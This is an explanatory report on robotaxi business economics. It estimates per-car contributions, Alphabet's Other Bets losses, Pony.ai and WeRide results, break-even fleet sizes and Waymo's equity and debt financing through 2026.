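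Chicago's experience shows the limits of taxing only ride-hailing. Although downtown rides fell, *The Short-term Impact of Congestion Taxes on Ridesourcing Demand and Traffic Congestion* found no statistically significant improvement in traffic. Some former riders may have driven instead, and untaxed private cars could fill any road space that opened up. A charge that also covered private cars would work better, though it would be much less popular. *Regulating Robotaxis* suggests acting while the industry is small, since a few fleets are easier to regulate than millions of car owners.

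Some cities are considering limits on the number of robotaxis. Washington, D.C., has discussed a cap of 200 and a per-mile fee, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Former Lyft Drivers Get Jobs Cleaning the Robotaxis That Replaced Them*. Waymo objects to fixed caps and says that a steep fee could hurt smaller operators.

A cap of 200 cars, at 19 rides a day each, would limit the fleet to 3,800 rides a day, too few to add much traffic or take much work from drivers. But the cap would also keep robotaxis scarce, so operators would have little reason to lower fares, however cheap their cars became.

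## Do operators make money yet?

None of the large robotaxi businesses is known to make a profit, although many of their cars probably earn more than they cost to run. The difference comes from company-wide costs, such as research and head office.

### Profit per car, per city and per company

A car is profitable if its fares cover its costs. A city is profitable if the fares collected there also cover the cost of the local launch. The company is profitable if its total fares also cover research, head office and the losses of any cities that still lose money.

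Suppose a company runs 4,000 base-case cars, with 400 in each of ten cities. Each car gives 19 rides a day at $15 each. Launching in each city cost $20 million, which is spread over five years without interest, and the company spends $2 billion a year on research and head office.

| Level | Yearly calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One car | $104,000 in fares − $60,000 in costs | $44,000 profit |
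| One city | 400 × $44,000 − $4 million | $13.6 million profit |
| The company | 10 × $13.6 million − $2 billion | $1.86 billion loss |

Shrinking the fleet would increase this loss, because each car removed saves $60,000 a year in costs but gives up $104,000 in revenue. A company losing billions can therefore have good reason to expand, as long as the new cars are as busy as the old ones.

### Alphabet's accounts

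Alphabet doesn't publish a profit or loss for Waymo. It includes Waymo in a division called Other Bets, which had $372 million in revenue and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026). The figures below for the first two quarters come from Alphabet (2026).

| Other Bets, 2026 | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $411 million | $2.10 billion | $1.23 billion |
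| Second quarter | $382 million | $1.80 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Third quarter | $372 million | $2.05 billion | $1.43 billion |
| Total | $1.17 billion | $5.95 billion | $3.90 billion |

The loss over nine months grew by 52% in a year. FutureSearch expects it to reach $8.1 billion for the whole of 2026.

If the entire third-quarter loss was Waymo's, and it gave 500,000 rides a week, it would have lost about $315 per ride. Cancelling a ride wouldn't save that much, because Waymo would still have to pay its engineers.

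Waymo's own loss is smaller than that of its division, Other Bets, which also includes Wing (drone delivery), Calico (biotechnology) and X (a research lab), according to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*. FutureSearch estimates Waymo's ride revenue at roughly $130 million a quarter, about a third of the division's revenue. The health company Verily left the division's accounts early in 2026, which helps explain why the division's revenue grew by only 8% in a year when Waymo's rides grew much faster. The internet provider GFiber is due to leave in the fourth quarter of 2026.

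Part of the loss is also an accounting effect of Waymo's rising valuation. When the valuation rises, the shares Waymo has promised to employees become more expensive, and Alphabet has to record the increase as a cost. FutureSearch cites a $2.1 billion charge of this kind in the last quarter of 2025. These charges use no cash and don't depend on how many cars are on the road.

Other Bets may leave out some of Waymo's costs too. Alphabet reports some shared AI research in a separate category, which lost $5.8 billion in the second quarter. If Waymo builds on that research, part of the cost of its technology appears there instead.

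Waymo therefore probably loses well under $8 billion a year, but there isn't enough public information to say how far under. It still has negative EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), according to Octus' *Driverless Taxi Service Waymo Seeking Up to $3B From Private Lenders*, which means it loses money even before counting the wear on its cars.

### Do Waymo's cars pay for themselves?

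Waymo hasn't published its profit per car, but outside estimates of its revenue allow a rough calculation. Sacra (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, estimates that Waymo's revenue was running at $355 million a year in February 2026, when it gave about 400,000 rides a week. At 500,000 rides a week, the same revenue per ride would bring in about $444 million a year. FutureSearch's estimate is equivalent to $520 million a year.

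That is $111,000 to $130,000 in annual revenue for each of the 4,000 cars. A $175,000 Jaguar would cost about $79,000 a year with the base case's other costs, leaving a contribution of $32,000 to $51,000. The average Waymo therefore probably pays for itself. The busiest cars in San Francisco must do much better, while some cars in newer cities may lose money.

All 4,000 cars together would contribute about $130 million to $200 million a year. Other Bets loses that much in about a week.

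### What Pony.ai includes

Pony.ai's measure turned positive in Guangzhou in November 2025 and in Shenzhen in February 2026, according to 虎嗅网. It compares a car's income with these direct costs:

- depreciation of the car and its driving kit
- charging
- maintenance
- remote assistance
- insurance
- ground staff

The measure excludes head-office research and expansion costs, and the published list doesn't include interest on the money used to buy each car. At 19 rides a day, interest on a $28,000 car financed at 8% over five years would add about 20 cents to the cost of each ride.

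The measure is reasonable for deciding whether to add another car in Guangzhou, but it can't show whether Pony.ai makes money. The company had an operating loss of $68.7 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to its filing for that quarter. It made a gross profit of $7.9 million on revenue of $44.6 million, but spent $60.1 million on research and $16.6 million on sales and administration.

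The net loss was much bigger, at $136.3 million, mostly because the company's financial assets fell in value. That decline has little to do with whether robotaxis are a good business, so the operating loss is more informative.

Even the operating figures cover more than robotaxis. Pony.ai's driverless lorry business brought in $18.0 million, slightly more than the $17.8 million from robotaxis. The robotaxi figure also includes money from supplying cars to partners, so fares came to less than that.

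Staffing is another reason for caution. Lou Tiancheng, Pony.ai's technology chief, says 100 robotaxis need only three people for daily operations. At that ratio, 2,768 cars would need about 83 people. Pony.ai had 481 operations employees at the end of 2025, though some of them presumably worked on lorries or tests. 虎嗅网 notes that the company hasn't fully explained whether the three include remote assistants, engineers or head-office staff.

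### WeRide, Baidu and Tesla

WeRide also says its cars have positive unit economics in Guangzhou. But according to the Chinese news report *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (红星资本局, 2026), more than 90% of WeRide's robotaxi revenue comes from abroad, so Guangzhou accounts for less than a tenth of it.

The table converts WeRide's figures at 6.7 yuan to the dollar. The company's operating loss is estimated as gross profit minus research, sales and administrative costs.

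| Third quarter of 2026 | Total revenue | Robotaxi revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's Other Bets | $372 million | About $130 million (FutureSearch) | $2.05 billion |
| Pony.ai | $44.6 million | $17.8 million | $68.7 million |
| WeRide | $48 million | About $15 million | About $55 million |

WeRide's net loss was 310 million yuan ($46 million), almost unchanged from a year earlier, but its adjusted loss, which excludes share-based pay, grew by 22%. The net loss makes the company's progress look better than it was. Administrative costs fell by 86%, largely because departing employees gave up share awards that WeRide had already counted as a cost. The company also lowered its depreciation by starting to spread the cost of its data-centre equipment over six years.

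WeRide's gross margin is 43%, compared with 17.8% for Pony.ai. The difference may come from WeRide's foreign business, which has better margins, and from the other products it sells.

Baidu emphasised growth in its latest results for Apollo Go. Driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170% from the previous quarter, and the Dubai fleet doubled, but neither figure shows whether the rides make money. Baidu can fund Apollo Go from its other businesses, so it can wait longer for a profit than Pony.ai or WeRide can.

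Tesla's cars may be cheap to build, but its accounts combine robotaxis with the rest of its car business, so outsiders can't tell from them whether the service covers its costs.

### The break-even fleet

A company breaks even when the contributions from its cars add up to its central costs. If it is already losing money, the number of cars it still has to add is:

> extra cars needed = uncovered central cost per year ÷ contribution per car per year

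Other Bets is losing about $8 billion a year. If each new car contributed $40,000 a year, near the middle of the estimate for Waymo's current fleet, the division would need 200,000 more cars to break even. That is about 15 times the number of yellow taxis in New York City. At 19 rides a day each, these cars would have to provide almost 27 million rides a week, more than 50 times what Waymo provides now.

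The answer depends heavily on both numbers. A base-case car contributes about $10,000 with 11 rides a day at $15, and would contribute roughly $70,000 at FutureSearch's estimate of Waymo's revenue.

| Uncovered central cost | $10,000 per car | $40,000 per car | $70,000 per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 billion | 800,000 cars | 200,000 | 114,000 |
| $4 billion | 400,000 | 100,000 | 57,000 |
| $2 billion | 200,000 | 50,000 | 29,000 |
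| $1 billion | 100,000 | 25,000 | 14,000 |

The top row is too pessimistic for Waymo, since some of the $8 billion belongs to other businesses. But even if Waymo's share were only half, it would need about 100,000 more cars to cover that amount at $40,000 per car.

BCG estimates that a service would break even with a much smaller fleet of 15,000 to 20,000 cars, which would contribute $600 million to $800 million a year at this rate. That estimate is for breaking even on operations, so it probably excludes most of Waymo's research spending.

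Pony.ai needs far fewer cars because it spends far less. Its operating loss is equivalent to about $275 million a year. The $28,000 Chinese car in the earlier example contributed $11,200 a year in China and $62,000 in a city with American fares. To cover that loss, Pony.ai would need about 24,500 more cars in China or 4,400 more in cities with American fares. This difference helps explain its interest in London.

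### Waymo's plan for 20,000 cars

People familiar with the plan, not Waymo, say the company will go from 4,000 cars to 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. DiMauro reported the plan first, and Reuters could not immediately get a comment from Waymo (*Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, 2026).

If each of the 16,000 extra cars contributed $40,000 a year, together they would contribute $640 million a year. That would cover 8% of an $8 billion loss, or 16% of a $4 billion one. To cover $4 billion, each new car would have to contribute $250,000 a year, more than twice what a base-case car collects in fares at $15 a ride. So Waymo will probably still be losing billions when it has 20,000 cars, even if everything goes to plan.

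The schedule looks difficult too. FutureSearch notes that Waymo had been adding 265 to 300 cars a month. To reach 8,000 by New Year, it had to add 4,000 in about ten weeks, and the following year's target requires another 1,000 a month. Waymo's November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, so the fleet was still far short of 8,000. Waymo has plenty of imported Ojai vans waiting, but it still has to fit them with sensors and find enough riders.

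Ridership has been growing more slowly than Waymo hoped. Tekedra Mawakana, its co-chief executive, set a target of one million rides a week by the end of 2026. In October, FutureSearch's central forecast was 750,000, and it gave Waymo about a one in ten chance of reaching a million.

If Waymo filled 20,000 cars at today's revenue per car, it would take in $2.2 billion to $2.6 billion a year. FutureSearch cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of $2.5 billion by 2030. The bank seems to expect either a slower expansion or less revenue from each car.

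### Who pays for the growth?

Shareholders have paid for most of the cost of robotaxi services so far. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 by selling new shares at a valuation of $126 billion, according to its *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). The investment firms Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia led the round, but Alphabet reportedly provided $13 billion of the money (Bloomberg, *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand*, 2026). Outside investors therefore put in only about $3 billion, and Alphabet is still taking most of the risk.

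Waymo never has to repay this money. Its shareholders risk losing it in exchange for part of a company that would be very valuable if robotaxis succeed. At 20 times yearly profit, Waymo would have to earn $6.3 billion a year to justify its $126 billion valuation. If each car beyond the break-even fleet earned $40,000 a year, Waymo would need about 158,000 of them. FutureSearch thinks the valuation is modestly too high.

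In October, Waymo also borrowed $5 billion, its first debt. The investment firms Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street led the loan, at a reported 5.25 percentage points over the benchmark interest rate (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*). Reuters had reported in September that the debt would have no credit rating.

The extra 5.25 points cost $262.5 million a year, about what 6,600 cars would contribute at $40,000 each. If the benchmark were 4%, total interest would be $462.5 million a year. Some of that interest is already in the base case, which includes 8% interest on each car. Raising that rate to 9.25% would add only about 3 cents per paid mile, so expensive borrowing hurts the company's overall finances more than the economics of each car.

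The high rate shows that lenders see a real chance of losing money. Octus reported that a loan of even $2 billion to $3 billion would be among the largest ever to a company with negative EBITDA. Waymo's intellectual property and the amount shareholders had invested attracted the lenders. To get their money back, they don't need Waymo to be worth $126 billion, because the loan is only 4% of that and lenders normally get paid before shareholders. But Waymo has to pay interest whether or not its cars are busy, so the loan makes a bad year riskier for the company.

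Cars are the smaller part of what Waymo has to finance. At $111,000 each, 16,000 Ojais would cost about $1.8 billion, leaving about $19 billion of the $21 billion raised through the share sale and the loan. That would cover a cash shortfall of $8 billion a year for 2.4 years, or $4 billion a year for almost five, though Waymo has already spent some of the money it raised in February.

### When partners buy the cars

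Pony.ai has much less to spend. It had $1.15 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of September 2026, and its operations and equipment used up $78 million in the third quarter. At that rate, the money would last about 3.7 years.

This money lasts longer because partners buy the cars. Pony.ai receives the licence fee, a payment when it delivers a car, and operating income while the car is in use. Product sales, mainly cars for partners, grew 124.5% in the first nine months of the year, compared with 66.0% for services. They now make up 46.6% of its revenue, so a good part of its recent growth comes from one-off deliveries.

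虎嗅网 points out that the partner takes on the risk of owning the car, but Pony.ai still bears the risk of weak demand. Suppose a partner buys the $28,000 car from the earlier example and pays Pony.ai a hypothetical $5,000 a year for the software.

| Rides per day | Car's surplus before the fee | Partner's surplus | Pony.ai's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | $11,200 | $6,200 | $5,000 |
| 14 | $5,300 | $300 | $5,000 |
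| 11 | $1,800 | −$3,200 | $5,000, if the partner keeps paying |

When demand falls, the partner loses money first. Pony.ai's income from existing cars may hold up for a while, but the partner is unlikely to order more. Repeat orders are therefore better evidence than first deliveries that the model works.

Sharing the surplus also makes it harder to cover central costs. If Pony.ai earned only $5,000 a year from each car, it would need about 55,000 more cars to cover its current loss, more than twice as many as if it owned them and kept the full $11,200. This estimate ignores any profit on selling the cars. Sharing lets Pony.ai grow with little capital of its own, but it has to grow much further before it breaks even.

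### Will a bigger fleet cover the central costs?

Optimists expect a bigger fleet to spread the central costs over more miles. If these costs stayed at $4 billion a year, the central cost per paid mile would fall from $34 with 4,000 base-case cars to $1.36 with 100,000. A company with a fleet of that size would have a large cost advantage over a newcomer.

Pony.ai's accounts offer some support, since its revenue grew by 75% in a year while its operating expenses grew by 3%. If gross profit kept growing at its recent rate of 69.5% a year and expenses at 3%, the company would break even in about four and a half years. Its cash would not last that long at the current rate of spending, but its losses would shrink along the way.

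Busier cars would also help. At $15 a ride, a base-case car that gave 30 rides a day instead of 19 would contribute about $90,000 a year instead of $44,000, before allowing for faster wear. The operator would then need half as many cars to break even. FutureSearch cites an estimate that a robotaxi could give at most about 40 rides a day.

Sceptics reply that central costs rise as the fleet grows. The loss at Other Bets has grown much faster than its revenue, though Verily's departure and share-based pay distort the comparison. If each additional car added $20,000 a year in engineering, mapping and management costs, a $40,000 contribution would fall to $20,000. Covering an $8 billion loss would then take 400,000 more cars.

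Each new city adds costs, but the launch is a fairly small part of the problem. Opening 20 cities at $20 million each costs $400 million, or $80 million a year over five years, which is about 1% of the Other Bets loss. A bigger danger is that cars in the new cities will give fewer rides. If the 16,000 cars Waymo wants to add gave only 11 rides a day at $15, they would contribute about $170 million a year instead of $640 million.

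Falling fares would do even more damage. If a car gives 19 rides a day, cutting every fare by $3 reduces its revenue by about $20,800 a year. A $40,000 annual contribution drops to about $19,200, and the number of extra cars needed to cover $8 billion rises from 200,000 to 417,000. Competition could also push down prices for technology suppliers, since Pony.ai, WeRide and Baidu are pursuing many of the same partners and ride-hailing apps have little reason to rely on one supplier.

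Costs per car will probably fall too, especially as Waymo replaces its Jaguars. A car that costs $50,000 less saves about $12,500 a year in the base case, which offsets a fare cut of $1.80. An operator can therefore pass some of its savings on to riders, but if competition forces it to pass on all of them, it can cover its central costs only by expanding its fleet.

FutureSearch expects Waymo's revenue to become noticeable in Alphabet's accounts by 2027 or 2028, but doesn't expect meaningful profit before 2029. Waymo would need so many cars to make a profit that even 2029 looks early, unless its central costs are much lower than the Other Bets figures suggest.
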